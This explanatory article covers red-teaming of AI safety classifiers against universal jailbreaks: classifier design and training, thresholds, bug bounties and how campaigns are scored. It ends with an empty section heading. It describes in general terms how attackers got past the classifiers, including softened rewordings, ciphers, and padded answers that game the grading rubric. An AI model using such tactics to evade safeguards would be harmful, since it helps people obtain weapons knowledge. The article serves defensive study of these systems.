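# Red-teaming of AI safety classifiers against universal jailbreaks

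## What safety classifiers do, and why universal jailbreaks matter

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that runs alongside a chatbot or other AI system and checks its inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain chemistry, write software and find flaws in it, and their developers worry that these abilities could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Their gravest worry is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When a user asks for dangerous help of this kind, the classifier should block the request or cut off the answer before the user has read anything useful. Some people look for ways around the classifiers, so developers pay others to look first, retrain the classifiers on what they find, and pay for another round of attacks. Much of the public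 evidence on how well these classifiers work comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and relies on them itself.

### Why refusal training is not enough

Developers already train the language models themselves to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to refuse questions about producing chemical or biological weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) attributes models' vulnerability to jailbreaks to the gap between training them to refuse and training them to follow instructions.

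Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which the company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, many of them versions of the most effective attacks then known, and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude blocked 14% of them on its own, and the system blocked more than 95% once classifiers were added. The 14% figure is weak evidence of how Claude responds to casual users, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already drawn a harmful answer from a model without safety training, as the research paper of the same name explains (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

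More refusal training seems to help less than one might hope. Sharma and colleagues trained a model further on attacks that had succeeded, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Making models more capable also helps little by itself. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's two years of attacking models for the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies compared models' scores on a graduate-level science test with their resistance in a public attack competition. The more capable models resisted only slightly better, and the large gains came from companies working on particular defences, such as separate classifiers or extra training for robustness. His team needed about five hours to break one model on biological misuse, an area its developer had worked to protect, and about ten minutes to break the same model on other kinds of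 harm.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The classifiers in Anthropic's first system are language models that the company trained to score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Another model generates the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The developer picks a threshold, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when a harmless text scores above the threshold, and someone with an innocent question gets a refusal. A false negative occurs when a harmful text scores below it, and the user gets dangerous help. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both at once requires a better classifier.

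Making a classifier harder to jailbreak can also make it refuse many more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues report that the first system Anthropic opened to a large group of outside attackers, with thresholds set for robustness, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. That was too much for a usable product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Across a million conversations, that increase would still add 3,800 refusals. If ten people in that million wanted a weapon (an invented number, and perhaps a high one), at least 3,790 of those refusals would affect people who had done nothing wrong. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the refusal rate to 0.05% with a redesigned system.

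Because real attacks are so rare, it makes sense to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first and then measure how many attacks the classifier catches at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this when they compared designs, setting each system's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. A developer may also accept more false alarms when it thinks the stakes have risen. For Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model with strong cybersecurity skills, Anthropic chose to block many requests that it knew were probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin", and the company accepted that it would frustrate users.

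### Two requests, start to finish

In Anthropic's first system, an input classifier scores the user's message and an output classifier scores the answer while the protected model is still writing it. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each token the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system can therefore stop an answer midway, without holding back the whole text for inspection.

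Anthropic uses the example of mustard, which its classifiers should allow, and mustard gas, which they should block. If a user asks how to make wholegrain mustard, the input classifier gives the message a score near zero and the guarded model starts to write. The output classifier's score stays low throughout the recipe, so the user sees the text appear as usual, with no sign that it was checked.

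If someone asks outright how to make mustard gas, a chemical weapon that blisters the skin and lungs, the input classifier scores the request well above the threshold and the system refuses. If they find a wording that the input classifier scores as harmless, the guarded model may still refuse because of its own training. If it starts to answer, the output classifier has better evidence than the request alone. Its score rises as the text moves from generalities to working instructions, and when it crosses the threshold the answer stops, leaving the user with a fragment. A successful jailbreak has to get past all of these defenses and still produce an answer that is correct and complete enough to use.

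The harmless requests that classifiers wrongly block are mostly those that resemble harmful ones. A student writing about gas warfare in the First World War uses many of the same words as an attacker, and Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in wrong refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

The two classifiers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The output classifier stops many well-known jailbreaks because a harmful answer in plain language is recognisably harmful, however strange the prompt. It does worse when the answer is disguised, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block messages that try to set up a code between user and model. Attackers still found ways past both classifiers, and Anthropic's 2026 design scores the answer together with the request that produced it.

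### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A person who coaxes one toxic sentence out of a chatbot has jailbroken it in some sense, but that isn't what these systems mainly exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak is one attack strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain and yields detailed answers to them. Davies compares it to a recipe that someone can use again and again to get accurate harmful information. A narrow jailbreak works only for particular requests or tasks. (Campaigns differ over how many test questions an attack must answer, and in how much detail, before it counts as universal.)

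Sharma and colleagues argue that developers should concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Their argument starts from uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone to carry out a harmful task. They consider a non-expert who wants to make a CBRN weapon and could not do so alone. Such a person usually can't tell a correct instruction from a confident mistake, so the model's help has to be reliable. The work has many stages and the novice needs guidance at most of them, so a single answer won't help much. The guidance also has to be detailed, because the difficulty lies in the specifics. A universal jailbreak provides reliable, detailed help throughout, which they say in effect gives the attacker a copy of the model with no safeguards.

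Sharma and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to show how much the length of a process matters. An attacker must complete *N* steps in sequence and wants the AI's help with each. In their first campaign, the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to at most six of ten questions across all submissions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of partial information. Under the strictest reading, in which the attacker needs a detailed answer at every step, the chance of getting them all is 0.6 to the power *N*, or about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and less than 0.004% for twenty. With a universal jailbreak, the chance at each step stays close to 1, so the length of the process hardly matters. They conclude that the safeguards could cut uplift by several orders of magnitude for long processes, though they call the model illustrative.

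The result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent and equally hard. In the paper's data, the easiest of the ten questions was jailbroken in more than 30 submitted reports and the hardest in four. A real attacker could also look up the easy steps, complete a partial answer from a textbook, or already know some of the chemistry. If only two of the twenty steps are difficult, the exponent is two instead of twenty, and the chance of getting through is 36%. A trained chemist stuck on a single step may need only a narrow jailbreak that covers that step.

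The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks seems strongest in the situation Sharma and colleagues described, where a novice attempts a long physical process. It is weaker for computer attacks, where a single working exploit can do damage. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published in AI Frontiers, objects that limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous, and Anthropic has partly conceded the point. Its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in July 2026, treats breadth as one of four factors. Reviewers can also raise the rating when a single output is bad enough, such as a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic and OpenAI, put forward a similar draft in November 2026, according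 to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### Paying people to break the system

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, a practice software companies adopted long before chatbots existed. Anthropic combined the two in its first large test, working with HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. It invited 405 people from 800 applicants, described the system's architecture to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer all the target questions.

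Developers also run fixed lists of known attacks, but these only measure resistance to what somebody has already thought of, while a person whose attack fails can look at the refusal and try something else. Anthropic made a related complaint in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. It said tests that send a single prompt and count refusals may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic expects people to find jailbreaks in its models whatever it does, and says it wants its own staff and partners to find the major ones first, while there is still time to fix them.

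Bounties can overstate or understate how vulnerable classifiers are to real attackers. In a public demonstration that Anthropic ran in February 2025, participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have had to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the vulnerability. Both conditions made the participants' task easier. However, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, participants in the earlier bounty could collect their money as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger. A few hundred volunteers also cannot represent every possible adversary.

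### Layers with holes

Designers of these systems don't expect any single check to stop every attack. Sharma and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents from James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, in which each layer of protection is a slice with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Extra layers therefore help only if their holes are in different places. Suppose two layers each miss one attack in twenty. If their misses are independent, one attack in 400 passes both. If they miss the same attacks, one in twenty still gets through.

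Some evidence suggests that the layers differ. Sharma and colleagues took a 10% random sample of the prompts from their bounty programme and measured how often each version of the system gave a harmful answer. A model with no safety training did so only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were often no longer harmful. Refusal training lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. However, the attackers had written these prompts for the full system. Against refusal training alone, they would have written different prompts and surely succeeded more than 14% of the time.

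Anthropic supplements its classifiers with other safeguards, including limits on who may use a model and offline monitoring, which can detect misuse after the fact. Even with all of these, the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. At the time of his talk, Davies's team had broken every model it had tried, although the time needed rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart.

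In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming competitions, put the chance that one attempt would break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. A break here means a single successful attempt, which is well short of a universal jailbreak. Still, if attempts were independent, a hundred of them at 1.4% each would have about a three in four chance of producing at least one break. Researchers don't yet know how far training against attacks can lower these rates, or how to tell from a finite number of attacks whether the rates are low enough.

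## How the classifiers are trained on synthetic attacks

Very few people ask Claude for help with a nerve agent, so its ordinary conversations would be of little use for training a classifier to block such requests. Sharma and colleagues instead used language models to turn a page or two of rules about what to forbid and what to allow into a large set of labelled questions and answers. They disguised many of these in the ways that attackers do, then used the resulting set to train an input classifier and an output classifier. They describe the method most fully for a pair of classifiers that block information about chemical weapons, though they leave out some details for security.

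An existing model can be prompted to judge each message without further training, and Anthropic had outsiders attack a system of that kind early on. Sharma and colleagues preferred to train classifiers because they can add examples of any weakness they find to the training data, and because they can use a smaller model that does nothing else, which saves computing power.

### The constitution

Anthropic calls its list of rules a constitution. The forbidden part of the chemical-weapons constitution mainly concerns Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It covers help with obtaining or producing these chemicals, preparing them for use, delivering them to a target, and evading checks by suppliers and export authorities.

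The permitted part is much longer. It includes harmless chemistry, such as cooking and school experiments, and harmless unrelated topics, such as gardening. It also includes hacking, fraud and bomb-making. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with those either, but these classifiers are meant to catch only content about chemical weapons, and the examples of other crimes help define that limit.

Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted examples in training improved robustness by more than 40%, compared with classifiers whose only harmless training data was a fixed pool of ordinary text. The likely reason is that the developer sets the threshold by how many false alarms it will tolerate. If a classifier gives high scores to harmless chemistry, the threshold has to be high too, and more attacks score below it. Good harmless examples lower those scores, so the developer can lower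 the threshold. Leaving out any one of the three permitted groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

The constitution is easy to change. In early experiments, the researchers identified which harmless topics a classifier tended to refuse, added them to the permitted list and retrained it, which reduced false alarms. To cover a new danger, they can write new rules and generate new training data. Anyone with access to the rules can read what the classifier is supposed to block, although its actual behaviour depends on what it learned from the examples.

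### From rules to examples

A helpful-only model, trained to assist users but not to refuse harmful requests, writes the first drafts. Sharma and colleagues prompted it for questions covering every category in the constitution, then for harmful and harmless answers to each question. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or strays off topic, so another model filtered out the accidental refusals. A refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag refusals.

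The researchers then changed the form of these examples while keeping their meaning. They translated them into other languages, had a model paraphrase them, varied the system prompt, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. A forbidden question is still forbidden in French, so each new version keeps the original's label, and one original can produce many training examples. Harmless text went through the same process, which should keep the classifier from treating French or an odd format as a sign of danger. Labels did not always carry over for ciphers, because the researchers counted any attempt to teach the model a new cipher as forbidden, whatever the message said.

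Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an early version of this training set had about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Sharma and colleagues later used more data and more kinds of transformation. They also included harmless text produced by outside contractors, but none from real users' conversations.

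### A model that writes attacks

Rewriting examples in known styles prepares a classifier for known attacks. Sharma and colleagues generated new ones through automated red teaming. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of existing jailbreak techniques and a forbidden question from the synthetic data, and asked it to write a new attack, which could span many turns of conversation. Other models judged whether the target had refused and whether its answer was harmful. They could then add the successful attacks to the training data.

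At first, training on every attack that the judges counted as successful made the classifiers worse. Many of these attacks had drawn answers to loosely related questions, which added noise to the training data. The classifiers also refused too many harmless prompts. The researchers therefore compared each answer with what a helpful-only model wrote when asked the forbidden question directly, and kept an attack only if the two overlapped enough. They balanced the remaining attacks with a nearly equal number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these attacks and questions generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

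The evidence on whether automated red teaming helps is mixed. Sharma and colleagues say it improved the classifiers that outsiders attacked in the bug bounty. They left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers, which produced Anthropic's best-known test result, because preliminary experiments showed that the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels unreliable. So the synthetic attacks used to train those later classifiers were mostly known techniques, which the researchers had varied and combined by the thousand. In a January 2026 post about its redesigned system, Anthropic still listed automated red teaming, along with examples written to be near the boundary between allowed and forbidden content, as something that could improve training data in future.

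### Two ways of reading

The researchers built both chemical-weapons classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were protecting. They started from a version of Haiku that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained as an assistant. This worked better than starting from the finished model, probably because the finished model had already learned a broad notion of harm. It might treat any talk of explosives as dangerous, for example, even though the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

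The input classifier receives the whole message inside a template that describes the task and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. Its score is based on the probability the model assigns to each possible ending. This method uses next-word prediction, which language models already do, and it performed better than the alternative Sharma and colleagues tried, adding a small new layer that outputs a number.

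Classifying a request alone is hard because the guarded model's response is not yet known. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a classifier that sees only the request has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model. A classifier that waits for the complete answer has much more information but makes the user wait. Streaming classifiers, such as Anthropic's output classifier, are a compromise.

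For the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues added a small layer called a value head, which turns the classifier's internal state after each token into a score. It was somewhat less accurate than next-word prediction, but it made streaming simpler to build. The classifier can also keep its earlier calculations as the answer grows, so it doesn't have to reprocess the text from the start at every token.

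A streaming classifier has to score partial answers, so its developers must decide what the correct score for a partial answer is. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) argues that many moderation systems do badly on partial answers because their developers trained them only on complete ones. It provides a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens. Sharma and colleagues avoided labelling tokens by giving each answer a single label, harmful or harmless, and training the classifier to predict that label from every prefix of the answer. Because these labels don't mark where the harmful content starts, the classifier has to learn this during training.

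### The training loss, with an example

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. Let an answer have tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The loss for the output classifier is

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

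The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ measures how well the model still predicts the next token of ordinary text. It discourages the model from losing its general knowledge of language while it learns the new task, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The sum adds a binary cross-entropy penalty at every token. If the classifier gives a probability of harm $p$, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the answer is harmful and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is harmless, so a confident mistake gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

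The simplest choice for $p$ is the score at the current token. But a streaming system can't take back a decision to stop, so a single high score ends the answer even if later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far.

Suppose a harmless answer has five tokens, the threshold is 0.6, and the classifier gives the (invented) scores in this table.

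| Token | Score | Highest score so far | Penalty using the score | Penalty using the highest so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | 3.8 |

In use, the score at the third token crosses the threshold and the system cuts off a harmless answer. With the ordinary per-token score, training penalises the classifier for this mistake once and credits it for the low scores at tokens four and five, even though the user would never have reached those tokens. With the cumulative maximum, training penalises it at tokens three, four and five, and the total penalty more than doubles.

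If the same five scores belonged to a harmful answer, the high score on the third token would be a correct detection. The per-token loss would still penalise the low scores that follow, for a total of about 9.6. The cumulative maximum gives about 6.4, because it doesn't require the classifier to keep flagging an answer it has already flagged.

The cumulative maximum has a drawback of its own. The penalties at tokens four and five now depend entirely on the score at token three, so training adjusts only that one score. Early in training, when the scores are close to arbitrary, this can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues got around it by mixing the two versions:

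$$p = (1-\omega)\times(\text{current score}) + \omega\times(\text{highest score so far})$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 three-quarters of the way through training. When it reaches 0.5, the fourth token in the example counts as 0.45, halfway between its own score of 0.20 and the earlier peak of 0.70.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a further difficulty in their 2026 paper. When two answers share a harmless opening but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, a plain penalty at every token pushes the classifier towards a score of 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. They found that a loss which gives most weight to the highest-scoring tokens, combined with averaging over neighbouring tokens, let through fewer attacks than the cumulative maximum did. They tested this on linear probes, a kind of classifier that needs much less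 compute and later became part of Anthropic's system, so the advantage may not carry over to full-sized classifiers.

An output classifier could also correctly flag an answer but stop it too late. Sharma and colleagues checked for this using 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold and asked a language model whether the text up to that point was harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts. Together with the 3.3% that the system never blocked, this means that at most about 4.5% of attempts gave the attacker something harmful.

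### Choosing the thresholds

The classifiers' raw scores run too high on real traffic, so fewer than half of the Claude.ai messages that score 0.5 are harmful. This happens because half the prompts in the early training set were harmful, while almost none are in real traffic. The developer has to set the threshold by testing the classifiers on realistic text.

The system has two thresholds, one for each classifier, and Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations. For each pair they measured how often the system refused harmless messages in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and in OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look harmful and aren't. They rejected any pair that broke one of three limits:

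- On WildChat conversations with several turns, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the model without classifiers.
- On single WildChat questions, the system could refuse at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, refusals could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

From the remaining pairs, the researchers chose the one that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset. The limits, and therefore the final system, depend on a judgement about how much annoyance users will put up with.

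Sharma and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same attacks on which they reported results. That would make the results look better than they should, but the effect is probably small because there were only two numbers to adjust and thousands of attacks.

### The automated test

The researchers built the test attacks from ten questions about chemical weapons. They combined jailbreak techniques from published research with others that Anthropic's testers had found in earlier prototypes, and added changes to the text such as translation. Some of these changes also appeared in the training data, so a classifier might have done well just by recognising them. The researchers therefore set apart 5,681 attempts that used only techniques absent from the training data. Some of these techniques were entirely new, and the team had designed others specifically to get past classifiers.

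The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's announcement reports this result for 10,000 synthetic prompts, while Sharma and colleagues describe the attempts as held out from training, so it is not quite clear how much of the figure comes from the 5,681. An attack counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the points that a helpful-only model typically makes, with a minimum of two harmful points. The bug bounty set a higher bar, requiring half, which makes the 4.4% somewhat more impressive.

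The researchers compared this with three systems in which they prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier. One was given only instructions, another reasoned step by step before deciding, and the last was given 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these, refused fewer additional harmless conversations and cost less to run, despite using a smaller model. Adding more examples to the prompt helped, but each one lengthens the text that the classifier must process for every message.

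The 0.38-point rise in refusals on Claude.ai amounts to 19 extra refusals among the 5,000 sampled conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. On 1,000 harmless chemistry queries that Sharma and colleagues picked from WildChat, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier chemistry test, so professional chemists might find the system irritating.

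The false-positive rate also depends on the constitution. When the researchers used the improved method with the broader constitution from the bug bounty, which covers other weapons of mass destruction besides chemical ones, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point figure therefore applies to guarding one subject, and a developer that wants to guard several should expect to refuse more requests.

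Sharma and colleagues estimated that running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing than running the model alone, based on a sample of 1,000 exchanges and Anthropic's prices for each model. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The input classifier therefore read more than thirty times as much text as the output classifier and accounted for nearly all of the extra computing. The estimate assumes an efficient setup, and it treats the output classifier as if it read each answer once at the end instead of during streaming.

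### Larger classifiers, more data, more disguises

Sharma and colleagues also studied what improves these classifiers. They changed one thing at a time and measured the share of attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

To test the effect of model size, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five models in the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same data. The larger ones consistently caught more. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attack, which suggests they had learned more about the dangerous content itself and relied less on the disguises in the training set. In a separate comparison at equal robustness, larger classifiers generally gave fewer false alarms on chemistry questions. The researchers take this as a sign that many false alarms come from limited understanding of chemistry, and they expect fewer as models improve.

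More training data substantially improved classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using more types of transformation generally helped too, although the researchers tested this with only a quarter of the training data.

Surprisingly, the output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out techniques were new to the input classifier but not really to the output classifier, since it reads only the answers, and an answer to an unfamiliar prompt can look much like any other. The held-out attacks also tended to make the guarded model's answers less sensible, and garbled text may look more suspicious. Some of the classifier's success may therefore come from catching poor answers that would have been of little use to an attacker. An attack that got past the input classifier and left the guarded model's abilities intact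 would be a harder test.

Given these trends, a developer can improve its classifiers by spending more on them. That expense is ongoing, because a larger classifier costs more for every message it reads, and 23.7% was already a lot for a commercial service.

### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

The 4.4% figure depends on which attacks the researchers put on their list, because there is no natural population of jailbreaks to sample from. A list with more old, well-known techniques would probably have produced a lower rate. The comparison with 86% is sounder because it uses the same list for both systems. It shows that the classifiers stopped most of a large and varied set of attacks that got past Claude alone.

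An average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed. At a rate of 4.4%, about 440 of 10,000 prompts get through. These could be isolated lucky hits, or they could come from one technique that works nearly every time, which would be far more useful to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues checked whether any single transformation had obtained answers to all ten questions, and none had. That is good evidence against a universal jailbreak among the techniques on the list, but weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't succeed by using different techniques for different questions.

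Most importantly, the researchers did not revise the attacks against this particular system, though they wrote some of them to defeat classifiers in general. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own experiments with classifiers that use less compute. They advised against taking the results at face value until people had attacked those classifiers directly. They also found that some classifiers did noticeably worse than others on synthetic data similar to their training data, but equally well on unfamiliar attacks. So even a carefully measured score on synthetic data can be a poor guide to how a classifier will handle new attacks.

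Overfitting gets worse as developers reuse the test. Sharma and colleagues recommend building an evaluation set for improving a system step by step, and developers would probably struggle to make progress without one. But each time they keep a change because it raised the score, they fit the system a little more closely to the attacks in that set. In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues warned that relying only on synthetic tests can cause this overfitting, and said that regular attacks by people remain essential. In Anthropic's public demonstration of February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

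## How a red-teaming campaign is scored

A red-teaming campaign can produce hundreds of thousands of messages, which its organisers have to reduce to a short claim, for example that nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. That claim depends on which questions the attackers had to get answered, how detailed the answers had to be, how many answers made an attack universal, and how the organisers counted hours. Anthropic set these rules for its first campaign, a bug bounty it ran through HackerOne, and later changed several of them, so even its own results are not fully comparable with one another.

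### Questions and unguarded answers

In the bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues asked participants to make the guarded model answer all ten questions on a list about CBRN weapons. These questions stand in for everything a would-be weapon maker might ask, so the choice of questions matters a lot. Some of the ten proved far easier to jailbreak than others, and the same classifiers would have looked much worse if tested only on the easier ones. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

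A good target question should also stay harmful however someone words it. *ClearHarm*, a set of test questions from the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a request for a bot that automates hate speech on social media. If someone removes the word "hate", any developer would allow the request, and the answer would still be very useful to a person who wanted the original bot. The dataset therefore contains only "single-use" requests, which are useful only for causing harm.

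The grader judges how detailed an answer is by comparing it with a rubric. To build the rubric, Sharma and colleagues put each question to a helpful-only model five times. They had a language model list the key phrases in each answer, grouped by topic, and then merge the five lists into one, keeping the points that most of the answers shared. A typical answer covered between 8 and 18 topics. They told the language model to leave out general knowledge, safety advice and any words from the question, since otherwise an answer could earn points by repeating the question.

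The researchers then scored the five answers from the unguarded model against the merged rubric. The average score, $\alpha$, is usually about two-thirds of the total points, because even an unguarded model doesn't cover every point in every answer. An answer from the guarded model passes if it earns at least a set fraction of $\alpha$. In the bug bounty, the pass mark was $\alpha/2$, rounded up to a whole point.

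This method measures how closely an answer resembles what the unguarded model would write. It doesn't check whether the chemistry is correct, so if the unguarded model makes a mistake in most of its answers, an answer earns a point for repeating it. The bar also varies by question, because when a question is open-ended or the model is unsure, its five answers have less in common and the average score tends to be lower.

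### A rubric for sourdough

Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake a sourdough loaf, and the five unguarded answers score 9, 8, 10, 7 and 8 on the invented twelve-point rubric below. Their average is 8.4. An answer has full detail if it scores at least that average, which takes nine points, and half detail if it scores at least half the average, which takes five.

Answer A replies to the softer question "How do I make good bread?" Answer B is a very long baking guide that covers a dozen kinds of loaf.

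| Key point | Any one of these earns it | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavening | "starter", "levain" | | 1 |
| Feeding the starter | "twice a day", "every 12 hours" | | 1 |
| Flour | "strong flour", "12% protein" | 1 | 1 |
| Water | "70% of the flour's weight" | 1 | 1 |
| Salt | "2% of the flour's weight" | 1 | 1 |
| Rest before salting | "autolyse", "30 minutes" | | |
| Working the dough | "stretch and fold" | | 1 |
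| First rise | "four to six hours" | | |
| Shaping | "banneton", "tight round" | | |
| Second rise | "overnight in the fridge" | | |
| Oven temperature | "230°C", "450°F" | 1 | 1 |
| Steam | "covered pot", "tray of water" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | 8 |

Answer A passes at half detail, although it describes an ordinary loaf made with packet yeast. Sourdough requires a starter, which the answer omits, but the rubric gives the starter the same weight as a tray of water. Answer B passes easily and comes within a point of full detail. But it gives several water proportions and oven temperatures for different breads, and a novice couldn't tell which ones are for sourdough.

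An answer with half the detail is therefore not necessarily half as useful. It can pass and still be useless because it omits the one step that matters, while a failing answer might give an expert the only number they were missing. Anthropic's automated tests require only a quarter of the detail, so three points would be enough to pass here.

### Attacks on the grader

The best reports in the first campaign succeeded in much the same way as answers A and B. Sharma and colleagues found that participants behind the most serious reports had mostly either reworded the questions to sound innocent or drawn out very long answers that earned points through their length. One published example scored eight points out of twelve without mentioning the substance in the question. The researchers read such answers by hand and judged many of them much less helpful than answers from an unguarded model. They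 concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here was the grading.

In the automated tests, a language model first turned any disguised answer into plain English, and a second step counted the rubric points. The researchers then gave another model the original question and asked it whether the answer covered enough to count. Separating this judgement from the counting reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful. The researchers did not use this last step in the bug bounty, where they relied on the rubric score. They asked participants to submit plain-English versions of their answers, and they reran the grading on the original messages when at least two answers had passed.

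These weaknesses distort the result in two directions. The count of answered questions is probably too high, since some of the "answers" were of little use, and this makes the classifiers look worse than they were. But participants who found that softened questions earned money had less reason to keep looking for a real way past the classifiers. Some of the campaign's hours therefore went into exploiting the rubric, and those hours are weaker evidence of how well the classifiers would resist someone who wanted a working recipe.

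The organisers also decide which reports to count. HackerOne received 113, of which the researchers excluded 17 as not applicable, 9 for attacking the wrong subject and 2 because a resubmission had replaced them, leaving 85. That seems reasonable enough, but Anthropic was assessing its own product. In AI Frontiers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors complain that developers evaluate outside testers' findings behind closed doors and have an incentive to play down their severity. (FAR.AI earns its reputation by finding such flaws, so it isn't a neutral party either.)

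Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 used a simpler grader, which made a different kind of mistake. Claude compared each answer with one from an unguarded model and judged whether the two shared enough detail. Because Claude has its own safety training, it sometimes refused to grade an answer. It refused about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most participants ran the grader again after a refusal. Anthropic calculated that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions.

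That figure is small, but it compares the grader with an improved setup of the same grader, not with a chemist's opinion, so it can't reveal cases in which both setups would pass a useless answer. Only four people passed all eight questions, so a single wrong decision on the last question could have changed the headline result. To address this, Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

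### What attackers get paid for

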